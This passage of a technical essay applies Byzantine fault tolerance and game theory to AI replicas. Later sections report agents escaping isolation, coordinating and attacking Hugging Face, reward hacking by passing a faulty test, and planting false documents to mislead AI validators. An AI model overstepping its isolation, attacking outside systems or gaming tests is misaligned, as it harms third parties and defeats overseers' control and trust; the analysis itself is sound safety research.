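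No rational replica sent a false message or benefited from a disagreement, and the network delivered every message on time. The protocol can tolerate two Byzantine replicas out of five, but only if the other three relay every message it requires. Clement and colleagues prove that this failure is possible whenever the protocol tolerates at least two faults and has more than f+2 nodes.

The repaired protocol, Just TRB, removes the saving. In every broadcast, each node must send every other node exactly two messages that take equal resources to send, using dummy messages if it has fewer than two commands to relay. The others can therefore tell when a node has skipped a message. They stop dealing with that node, which must then do penance in later broadcasts to stay in contact with the rest.

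This makes the protocol require considerably more messages. In a group of five, each node sends 40 messages over five broadcasts, one of which it leads. Under the original protocol, it would send 16 if all the leaders were correct, or 11 if it were lazy.

The proof also sets a minimum value for the service. For five nodes of which up to two are Byzantine, the formula works out to

β + 4v ≥ 40γ

where β is what a node gains when the group accepts its own command, v is what it gains each time the group agrees, and γ is the cost of one message. If an owner values the service less than this, the node may do better by sending nothing at all. The designer can calculate γ from the price of bandwidth, but has to estimate β and v for each owner.

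### Making use of altruists

Just TRB gives altruistic and rational nodes the same instructions, so it gains nothing from owners who would willingly do more. Martin's protocol benefits from them by having each node report whether its machine is busy or idle, and the group prefers idle nodes for relaying messages. In his example, relaying is a tenth as burdensome for an idle node as for a busy one.

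Nobody can check these reports, so rational nodes always claim to be busy. Martin allows for this by giving each rational node a "rational envelope", a set of acceptable behaviours that here includes both telling the truth and lying about being busy. He then proves two things:

- The protocol is safe and live whichever behaviours the rational nodes choose from their envelopes.
- For any behaviour outside the envelope, a rational node can find one inside that is at least as good for it.

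The protocol needs f+3 nodes in a synchronous network and assigns f+2 of them to relay messages. If all nodes are rational, they share the work equally over time. Any idle altruists take on more of it. *How to Leverage Altruism* (Martin and Alvisi, 2007) points out that without altruists, performance falls back to that of an incentive-compatible protocol.

A wrong guess about the number of altruists therefore only reduces efficiency, but the protocol can still break if the guess about the rational nodes is wrong, because punishment keeps those nodes inside their envelopes. Martin adds that punishment has to be credible. If it leaves the punisher worse off, a rational node that notices a violation will ignore it.

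In their 2011 review *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, which has the same main title as the 2006 paper, Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern suggest that "obedient" would be a better word than "altruistic". For example, most users of the file-sharing program BitTorrent keep sharing after their own download has finished, even though they seem to gain nothing by it. They may be leaving the software on its default settings.

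### Coalitions and arbitrary players

BAR counts colluding nodes as Byzantine, but a coalition may be rational too. The 2006 paper by Abraham and colleagues treats the two separately. It calls participants players and defines three properties of a protocol:

- It is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that makes any of its members better off.
- It is t-immune if up to t players can do anything at all without making the others worse off.
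- It is (k,t)-robust if no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, whatever up to t other players do.

A Nash equilibrium is the case where k = 1 and t = 0. Under the strict definition of resilience, a protocol fails if even one member of the coalition gains, which covers a player who has taken over several machines or pays others to help. The 2011 review uses a weaker definition, in which a protocol fails only if all the members gain.

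The review also shows why a protocol needs both properties. Suppose everyone in a negotiation receives 2 if they all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave receive 1 and those who stay receive nothing. No coalition can do better than 2, so staying is resilient against coalitions of any size. But if one player leaves for no good reason, the others receive nothing, so staying isn't even 1-immune.

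The 2006 paper applies these ideas to secret sharing, in which each player holds a share of a secret. If revealing the secret takes all the shares, a player who has received everyone else's has no reason to send its own, and may prefer to be the only one who knows the secret.

The solution is to have the players exchange shares in repeated rounds. In each round, the shares reveal the real secret with probability α and a dummy value otherwise, and nobody knows which until they combine the shares. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good.

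Suppose a player gains 10 if everyone learns the secret, 25 if it alone learns it and nothing if nobody does. A player that withholds its share gains 25α on average, compared with 10 for cooperating, so cooperating is at least as good if α is at most 0.4. At α = 0.4, the exchange takes 2.5 rounds on average. But a player that values sole knowledge at 50 would then gain 20 on average by withholding, so it will cheat. The designer has to know the players' utilities, or at least a safe bound on them, to choose α.

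### How many players robustness requires

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out how many players are needed for a more general task. Suppose the players could solve a problem robustly with the help of a mediator, a trusted party that collects private information and advises each player. The bounds give the number of players who can achieve the same result just by exchanging messages:

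| Requirement | Players for k = 1, t = 1 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | 7 | No knowledge of utilities |
| n > 2k + 3t | 6 | Known utilities and a way to punish deviation |
| n > 2k + 2t | 5 | A broadcast channel; a small gain from deviating remains possible |
| n > k + 3t | 5 | Cryptography; a small gain from deviating remains possible |
| n > k + t | 3 | Cryptography and a trusted list of public keys; a small gain from deviating remains possible |

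All of these bounds are tight, meaning that with fewer players some mediated solutions are impossible to reproduce under the same conditions. A particular problem may need fewer players.

The first requirement is the usual 3f+1 with f = k + t. Without cryptography or a broadcast channel, a designer who doesn't know what the rational players want therefore needs as many players as if they were Byzantine. A designer who knows their utilities and has a punishment that works on them needs one fewer player for each member of the coalition.

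A more basic problem arises if sending a message lowers the sender's utility at all. The 2011 review by Abraham and colleagues shows that no fault-tolerant protocol that requires communication can then be even (1,1)-robust. If A sends the first message to B, and B is an arbitrary player that never communicates, A would have done better not to send it. Robustness requires that A can't gain by deviating, whatever B does, so the protocol is not robust, however many players there are.

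BAR avoids this result through its pessimism premise. A node's choice has to be the best one only against the worst that Byzantine nodes can do to it, not against everything they might do. The review acknowledges that if Byzantine nodes behave differently, the rational nodes' strategy may be far from the best one available. It also notes that several systems built this way can't admit new members while running and waste bandwidth on padding.

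A third approach is to tolerate small gains from cheating. The review describes a live video system by Li and others in which nobody can gain more than 10% by deviating. Few owners may want to install unfamiliar and possibly malicious software for a gain that small. The designer still has to know roughly what owners value, but doesn't have to remove every small advantage of cheating.

### Adversaries who fear being caught

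In one of their proofs, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern model a rational player as "a Byzantine process that is afraid of being detected". Cryptographers study a similar participant. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) considers parties that want to compute a joint result without revealing their private data to each other. Earlier work usually assumed either that corrupted parties follow the protocol or that they may do anything. A covert adversary may also do anything, but doesn't want to be caught cheating.

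Whatever the adversary wants, the protocol guarantees that if the adversary deviates in a way that would let it cheat, the honest parties will detect this with good probability. The designer only has to predict whether that probability is high enough to deter the adversary. These protocols are highly efficient because they accept some chance of successful cheating.

Suppose an adversary gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if caught, and the probability of detection is p. Cheating pays if

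(1−p)G > pL

or, rearranged, if p < G/(G+L). A 50% chance of detection is enough if being caught costs at least as much as success would gain. If it costs nine times as much, 10% is enough. But an adversary who doesn't mind being caught will cheat anyway, and at 50% it succeeds half the time. If the result opens a sluice gate, detecting the fraud afterwards doesn't bring the water back.

Someone also has to impose the punishment. In some later protocols, the honest parties obtain evidence of cheating that outsiders can check. This evidence serves the same purpose as BAR's proofs of misbehaviour, and an employer or a court could act on it.

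### Deposits and penalties in blockchains

Blockchains have the same problem as cooperative backup, with more money at stake. Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, argue that blockchain protocols should tolerate both rational and Byzantine users instead of assuming that everyone who isn't malicious follows the rules. Some analyses leave out altruists and treat every participant as either Byzantine or intent on increasing its holdings.

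Many blockchains set the loss L directly by requiring each replica to put down a deposit, which it forfeits if signed messages prove that it broke the rules. In Basilic, for example, two contradictory votes from the same replica are enough proof.

The size of the deterrent depends on the overlap between quorums. If a decision among 100 replicas needs 67 votes, two conflicting decisions are possible only if at least 34 replicas sign both. With deposits of $1 million each, those replicas stand to lose at least $34 million, so an attack that gains them less is unprofitable.

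This holds only if the group can collect the deposits. If the attackers can withdraw their money before anyone compares the votes, their expected loss shrinks, falling to $17 million with a 50% chance of collection. Deposits also work less well against silence, because penalizing it would punish honest owners with slow connections. No penalty deters a replica that equivocates because of a software bug.

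The gain is harder to estimate than the loss, because part of it may come from outside the system. An attacker could bet on a fall in the currency's price, or work for a competitor. In BAR's terms, such an owner has an unknown utility function and counts as Byzantine. Every other owner could make the same bet, so if the designer has underestimated what an attack is worth, the mistake may apply to all 100 replicas.

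## AI components that follow the protocol and are still wrong

A replica can give a wrong answer even if it has no selfish owner, intruder or broken hardware. A language model may misread the water gauge and recommend "shut" when the gate should open. It still sends that answer on time, in the right format and to everyone. Designers who replicate such models disagree about which fault class these mistakes belong to, and the class determines how many replicas they need.

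### Treating a wrong answer as a crash

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) treat model errors as crash faults, the mildest class, because the errors are not adversarial. They conclude that 2f+1 agents can tolerate f errors, where a Byzantine protocol would need 3f+1. Their system splits a business task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small steps and gives each step to five AI agents that run on different models. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise the system adds agents, up to 13 in total.

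However, a wrong answer is not a crash, and crash-tolerant protocols depend on everything a replica sends being correct. In Raft, for example, the other replicas copy the leader's command without checking whether it is correct, so one mistaken leader is enough to shut the gate. If model errors were crashes, voting would also be unnecessary, because any answer that arrived would be right. Schneider requires only f+1 replicas in that case.

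A better argument for 2f+1 is that all the agents send their answers to a single program, which counts them. Because that program is the only receiver, an agent can't send different answers to different receivers, so a wrong answer is a symmetric fault in the Thambidurai–Park model. With no asymmetric faults and no relay rounds, that model's bound becomes n > 2s + b, where s is the number of wrong answers and b the number of missing ones. Five agents can therefore tolerate two wrong answers, or one wrong answer and two missing ones. The argument doesn't assume that model errors are non-adversarial, since the bound holds even if the wrong answers are malicious.

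The Six Sigma system needs a reliable vote counter because it has no backup for one. The counter compares numerical representations of the answers to decide which ones mean the same thing, and a language model then picks the best answer from the winning group. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" could end up in the same group.

The other requirement is that no more than f agents are wrong at the same time. Patel and colleagues estimate how often this holds by assuming that agents err independently. If each agent errs 5% of the time, at least three out of five err in 0.116% of cases. For 13 agents, they report 3.4 errors per million, the "Six Sigma" target in manufacturing, although their formula gives about 1 per million. They present 3.4 as the result of an evaluation on three business uses, but they state in an appendix that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial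 probability formula".

Their own figures contradict that assumption. On a scale where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that agents always err together, they put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. They also give a formula for correlated errors:

P(wrong) = (1−ρ) × P(wrong if independent) + ρp

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. Going from five agents to 13 then reduces the error rate only from 0.51% to 0.40%. Patel and colleagues say that 11 agents can meet the target with a correlation as high as 0.99, but that figure comes from a mistake in rearranging the formula. Eleven agents miss the target even with independent errors, and 13 meet it only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

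The votes also suggest that errors cluster. If five agents each err independently 5% of the time, two or more will be wrong in about 2.3% of steps. Patel and colleagues report contested votes, such as a 3–2 split, in about 11% of steps. Some of these may be equivalent answers that the program failed to group together, but several agents probably also err together on ambiguous steps.

### Epistemic faults

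He and Yu put this kind of mistake in its own class, the epistemic fault, which is a wrong judgment by a participant that otherwise follows the protocol perfectly. The participant proves its identity, answers in time, signs the right message and never contradicts itself. In their example, an operator asks to give a software account write access to a live system. Several AI validators read the same request and policy, and a quorum approves the change even though it breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system separate.

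Suppose ten AI validators vote on proposed gate commands, and a safety rule forbids opening the gate while anyone is working in the channel below. Eight signed approvals look the same whether or not the channel is empty. This kind of ambiguity lets He and Yu prove that no decision rule based only on identities, signatures and votes can guarantee a valid decision. The designer has to add something else, such as a program that can check the safety rule exactly, independent evidence, or a limit on how many validators will approve the same invalid command.

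Their model uses such a limit. It has N validators and makes three assumptions about them:

- At most f validators are Byzantine.
- At most e of the others approve any one invalid command.
- At most u of the others fail to approve a valid command, because they reject it, abstain, time out or send something the system can't use.

The designer then chooses q, the number of approvals a command needs. An invalid command can collect f approvals from Byzantine validators and e from mistaken ones, so blocking it requires

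q > f + e

Two conflicting commands must not both pass, so the overlap between any two quorums, which is at least 2q − N validators, has to exceed the number that might vote for both. A mistaken validator votes only once, so that number is f:

2q − N > f

Finally, a valid command has to be able to pass even if the Byzantine validators stay silent and u of the others don't approve it:

q ≤ N − f − u

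With N = 10, f = 1 and u = 1, the second condition requires at least six approvals and the third allows at most eight. The first condition depends on e:

| Mistaken approvals (e) | Approvals needed to block an invalid command | Quorums that meet all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | none |

At e = 7, an invalid command could collect eight approvals, and a valid command might collect no more than eight, so no quorum size can guarantee both that valid commands pass and that invalid ones fail.

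A designer could instead count mistaken validators as Byzantine. Three mistaken validators (e = 3) and one Byzantine validator (f = 1) would then count as four Byzantine faults, and tolerating them would require 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 validators. He and Yu's model needs fewer because it assumes that a mistaken validator never votes for two conflicting commands.

A suitable quorum exists if N is greater than both 3f + 2u and 2f + e + u. The first condition is UpRight's requirement, with unusable votes in place of silent replicas. Mistaken approvals don't increase the number of validators needed until e exceeds f + u, and each one beyond that requires one more. A vote among 2e + 1 agents with a trusted counter is the special case where f = 0 and u = e.

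The limits e and u apply to different commands, so a designer has to measure both. Validators that approve everything have a u of zero, but all of them will approve an invalid command. Stricter instructions would lower e but probably raise u.

In Basilic, a mistaken validator would count as benign because it sends no conflicting messages, but Basilic's bound doesn't cover whether the agreed command is good.

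### Copies of one model

Suppose seven of the ten validators are copies of one model with the same instructions, and a command needs seven approvals. If the model overlooks the problem in one invalid command out of 1,000, all seven copies approve that command and it passes. Adding a hundred more copies doesn't help as long as the copies can still reach the quorum by themselves. He and Yu prove that, in general, the chance of approving an invalid command is at least the chance of the copies' shared mistake.

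Raising the quorum above the number of copies removes this floor, but the copies may also reject a valid command together. If g copies always err together, both e and u are at least g. With ten validators and f = 1, the conditions then limit g to at most 3, and the quorum has to be six. The ten validators must therefore include at least four different models, no two of which may make the same mistake at the same time.

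He and Yu use invented figures for seven validators and f = 1 to illustrate the benefit of mixing models. They suppose that seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, which leaves no workable quorum. For validators from three model families, they suppose e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. Measurements are needed to show whether real models differ that much.

### When an attacker chooses the question

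A designer can estimate e by giving the validators commands already known to be invalid and counting the approvals. The resulting limit holds with some probability. To be 95% confident that the limit fails for fewer than one invalid command in a million, the designer needs about three million test commands without a failure. He and Yu recommend that estimates expire, typically after 30 days, and that operators discard them sooner if a model, document source or software tool changes.

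Even a good estimate applies only to commands like those in the test. Suppose one invalid command in 1,000 gets approval from more than e validators. If the commands come from ordinary operators, few of the invalid ones will pass. An attacker who can propose commands may be able to try thousands on the same models in private and submit only one that enough of them approve. The limit then fails every time, although the estimate was correct for ordinary commands.

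The attacker can also plant false information in a document that all the validators read. This can work even when every validator follows the protocol and f is zero. The designer must then either show that e holds for every command the attacker might choose or count towards f every validator the attacker can influence, as He and Yu acknowledge. If a planted document can mislead most of the validators, neither option leaves a workable quorum. Barbieri and colleagues' distinction between accidental and malicious faults therefore applies to the input as well as the replica.

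### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. For another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

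Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for those two factors. Choosing more accurate models therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options seem plausible to almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this using how often other models gave the same wrong answer to the same question. The paper tests 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. On its scale for pairs of models, 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 means that whenever either model errs, both give the same wrong answer.

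Tieman and Markou also measured how differently the models write by testing how much one model's text helps to compress another's. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the most different pairs 0.086. A designer who picks models that write differently might halve the excess of shared errors but would not remove it. Picking models whose answers differ in meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. The study covers only pairs and doesn't test whether a larger group chosen for differences in writing makes better decisions.

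A smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku were both wrong on 15 of 46 difficult science questions, and on ten of those 15 they chose the same wrong option, about twice the rate expected by chance.

For numerical answers, the correlation between errors shows how much an extra opinion is worth. The average of n estimates whose errors have correlation ρ is as precise as the average of

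n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that make rough estimates of unknown quantities. Thirty such estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.7.

Larger models' errors can be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a different method for 17 models that answer questions about images, and finds them equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

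A designer still can't determine e from these correlations. Two groups can have the same error rate and the same pairwise correlation yet differ greatly in how often many members fail at once, as He and Yu point out. For example, 13 agents might each err 5% of the time, with a pairwise correlation of 0.08. If the correlation comes from rare events that affect all 13, a majority is wrong about 4,000 times in a million. If it comes instead from a class of hard questions, which make up 40% of the total and on which the agents err independently, a majority is wrong only about 170 times in a million.

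The designer needs a direct count of how many models fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides one for 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

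Part of that gap arises because weak models can outvote strong ones. But if the models had the same individual scores and their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Fifteen voters are supposed to tolerate seven wrong answers, but more than seven models were wrong on at least 15.7% of the questions. On 27 questions (9%), at most three of the 15 models were right.

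A few of those 27 questions referred to a document the models didn't have, and one contained an error. These flaws make the models look worse than they are, but replicas in service can also all lack the same document. He and Yu warn that shared evidence can matter more than any difference between models.

### When the models run the protocol themselves

He and Yu assume that every non-Byzantine validator follows the voting protocol, which is reasonable if ordinary software handles the messages and the model supplies only the judgment. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests what happens when language models have to reach agreement by talking to each other.

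Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In each round, it proposes a number, gives a reason, reads the other agents' messages and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if the vote ends the game when all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

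Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without malicious agents, and only 41.6% succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models they used, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Merely warning Qwen3-14B that malicious agents might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

They then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent greatly reduced the success rate, although malicious agents had to send the same message to everyone and so could not equivocate. Most failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result. The timeouts are failures of liveness, which He and Yu's model would count as unusable votes.

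Both models are small and date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The experiment is still a good reason to leave the protocol to ordinary software, because in the games without malicious agents, a one-line program that adopts the lowest starting number would have succeeded every time after a single exchange of messages.

### Counting mistaken and malicious agents together

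*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information, even if it follows the protocol and is merely confused or not very capable. The paper rejects the distinction between mistakes and malice because the other agents can't tell a mistaken agent from a malicious one.

In their method, agents improve their answers over several rounds. Each round has four steps:

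1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours in the network.
2. It scores every answer it receives, and its own, for how likely the answer is to be correct.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It reconsiders its own answer in the light of the rest.

F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours an agent may have, including mistaken ones. The network also needs enough links that discarding F answers doesn't split it into isolated groups.

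An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on each agent's reported confidence in its own answer, so a malicious agent can claim to be certain. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 mathematics problems with four strong agents, two weak ones and one malicious one. After six rounds, the majority of the non-malicious agents was right on 73% to 75% of the problems with the new method and on 47% to 50% with CP-WBFT.

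In a harder test, four agents running GPT-5.6 faced three malicious ones. The four had solved every problem when working alone. After six rounds of discussion, their accuracy fell to 10% with the old method and 93% with the new one. The filter prevented most of the damage, but the agents were still less accurate than they had been alone.

The method depends on how well agents score each other. If several models share a misconception, they will give the right answer a low score and may discard it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of malicious behaviour, in which an agent sends a weak model's answers and claims full confidence in them.

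Their reason for merging the two classes is less convincing for a system that votes. UpRight sets separate limits for silent and lying replicas and doesn't need to identify which are which. He and Yu's conditions also require only that the numbers stay within the limits. The number of validators needed depends on whether a mistaken agent can vote for two conflicting commands. If it can, the designer has to count it as Byzantine, and the example with ten validators needs 13.

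An agent that uses a language model to write a separate reply to each neighbour may equivocate by accident, because the model may answer "open" the first time it is asked a question and "shut" the second. Ordinary software can prevent this by asking the model once, signing the answer and sending identical copies to everyone. The software can't limit how many models give the same wrong answer, so e remains a prediction.

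## AI components that may have goals of their own: is worst-case malice the right assumption?

A model that makes a mistake can send exactly the same message as a model that pursues a goal of its own. If a sluice-gate model recommends "shut" when the gate should open, it may have misread the gauge, or it may have read the gauge correctly and recommended "shut" because a closed gate served some other purpose. The difference appears over time, because models tend to make mistakes on hard questions, while a model with a goal of its own can answer correctly for months and give a wrong answer only when it will have the most effect, for example when two other replicas are offline.

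Developers decide what to reward during training, but they can't reliably verify what goals the trained model has. A designer who uses one as a replica therefore has to choose a fault model without knowing what the replica will try to do.

### The case for assuming the worst

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) make the most direct proposal, which is to treat each AI module as a Byzantine node and run 3f+1 modules on the same input. The modules differ in design and training data, and each is isolated so that it can affect the result only through its vote. They consider protocols that tolerate only crashes, such as Raft, insufficient because an AI module might produce actively misleading output.

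The argument has three premises:

- An AI module may mislead on purpose.
- Only a Byzantine protocol can cope with misleading output.
- No more than f modules mislead at the same time.

The first is hard to dispute, since a designer who can't verify a module's goals can't rule it out. The second is too strong, because 2f+1 modules can outvote f misleading answers, whatever the motive, as long as no module can send different answers to different receivers. In a five-module version, deVadoss and Artzt allow the system to act once three or four modules approve. Three approvals are too few if one module can equivocate in this way, because two groups of three out of five may have only that module in common.

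The third premise is a forecast, and deVadoss and Artzt accept that their guarantee no longer holds if one flaw affects more than f modules. They also point out that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision.

AI safety has a more general argument for worst-case assumptions, which starts from the idea that the rarity of mistakes offers no protection if something is looking for them. Suppose one gate command in a million would pass every check and cause a flood. Random errors will almost never produce that command, but a model that aims to cause a flood and can identify the command will propose it the first time.

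The chance that training produces a harmful model depends on how common such models are among those it could produce, because the training process doesn't search for harmful ones. This suggests that a fault model should use probabilities to estimate how many replicas have harmful goals, but assume the worst about what those replicas do once they are running. The Byzantine model already separates the two, because it limits the number of faulty replicas but not their behaviour.

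Several components are much more likely to be harmful at once if they are copies of one model. If each training run has a 5% chance of producing a model with a harmful goal, seven independently trained models have about a 0.4% chance of including three or more harmful ones, while seven copies of a single model have a 5% chance of all being harmful.

Another reason to assume the worst is that a solution for the worst case also covers every milder one. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure when fewer messages are read. Similarly, a protocol that tolerates f malicious replicas also tolerates f mistaken ones. But some worst cases have no solution, such as when every replica may be malicious. No voting protocol helps then, so the designer has to make a milder assumption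 about at least some of the replicas.

### The case for a milder assumption

People who favour an intermediate model can argue that most failures seen so far are not malicious. Many are plain errors. Others are reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the models do this even though they know users don't want it. But the model's aim is to get its task passed, which is much narrower than aiming to make the dam fail.

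A designer can model ordinary errors separately and still allow for malice. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) assumes that honest agents' poor answers follow a known probability distribution, while Byzantine agents may do anything, including collude and send conflicting answers. One group of agents writes answers and another scores them. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, so a dishonest minority of scorers has limited influence.

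In Jo's tests, malicious writers inserted advertisements or changed numbers, and malicious scorers gave the tampered answers full marks and honest answers zero. Agents that follow such a script are easier to deal with than agents that choose how dishonest to be. A scorer may need to add only a few points to make its preferred answer win, and that would look like an honest difference of opinion.

Another argument for a milder assumption is that it requires less computation. According to deVadoss and Artzt, tolerating one fault can take four times the computation of a single model, and Patel and colleagues treat model errors as crashes to use fewer agents. But going from 3f+1 replicas to 2f+1 saves at most a third. The saving may be even smaller if the system separates ordering commands from executing them, as UpRight does, because the additional replicas then don't have to run a model. If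 ordinary software decides which question and which gauge reading to send, a system that tolerates one fault needs three models to answer, and the fourth machine can be a cheap server. This works as long as the answers are easy to compare, as "open" and "shut" are.

The last argument is that Byzantine tolerance doesn't provide its guarantees if all the replicas run the same model. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that a bias in the training data or a weakness in the prompt can make validators from one model family fail identically. The number of bad replicas may also grow while the system runs. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how one compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents until the whole network is compromised.

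This objection is correct, but it doesn't favour a milder model. UpRight, XFT and the Thambidurai–Park model also limit the number of faulty replicas, and a flaw that every replica shares exceeds those limits too.

A Byzantine protocol for seven replicas tolerates two malicious ones, but that bound is for replicas that depend on each other's messages. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) seems to show AI agents exceeding it. Groups of seven language-model agents working on school mathematics problems kept their consensus in most network layouts with six malicious members, probably because an honest agent can solve such a problem itself and ignore the others. In the number-choosing game run by Berdoz and colleagues, agents could not work out the right answer alone, and even one malicious agent did serious damage. Reading a gauge is more like the mathematics problem if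 each replica has its own sensor, and more like the game if one replica reads the gauge and tells the rest.

### Unverified goals under the BAR definition

An AI with unverified goals doesn't qualify as a rational node in the BAR model, though that class seems to offer a middle way, because the designer has to know a rational node's utility function. Aiyer and colleagues count a node as Byzantine if it is "optimizing for an unknown utility function", which describes such an AI exactly.

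The Byzantine label describes what the designer knows about an AI's goals, so an AI with that label may still follow the protocol faithfully for as long as it runs. But until somebody establishes what it is trying to achieve, it counts towards the limit of (n−2)/3 Byzantine nodes. With eleven replicas the limit is three, so the BAR proofs guarantee nothing if all eleven run models whose goals nobody has verified.

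A designer would need good evidence about an AI's motives to move it into the rational class. An incident in July 2026 shows how hard that evidence is to get.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and intended to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal model, and most or all of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

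If those 1,200 agents had been replicas in a Byzantine protocol, it would have tolerated up to 399 faulty ones. But the incident doesn't show how often AI replicas go wrong, because the agents weren't a random sample and weren't voting on a shared decision. They were at most about 6% of all the agents OpenAI had started, and many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

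The attack shows that the agents didn't go wrong independently. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. The agents also divided up the work, and some assigned tasks to hundreds of others, although their instructions didn't ask them to cooperate. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may partly explain this.

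But copies of a model don't always act alike. A LessWrong forum comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes the reasoning of an agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

METR also examined why agents joined. It used AI to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and an agent could have several motives:

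| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored their work, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

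This looks like reward hacking on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automated scorer.

But their narrow motive didn't keep the agents within their task. They often recognised that they were going beyond it, and they attacked an outside company anyway because they thought it might help. A fault model has to limit what a replica does, and assuming that the replica only wants a good score doesn't do that. Such a replica might equivocate, withhold a log or stay silent if it expected this to improve its score.

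The evidence about motives is also weak, so designers can't yet rely on it. METR had no time to check the labels carefully. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for the analysis, and it can't rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate which motives drove serious incidents and where those motives came from.

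### How one agent's cheating spreads to others

We can't tell from the incident whether contact caused the misconduct, because the agents involved had partly selected themselves. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments, six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so any correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code that failed the faulty test, while a cheating agent made it pass.

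When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see each other's earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if they had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

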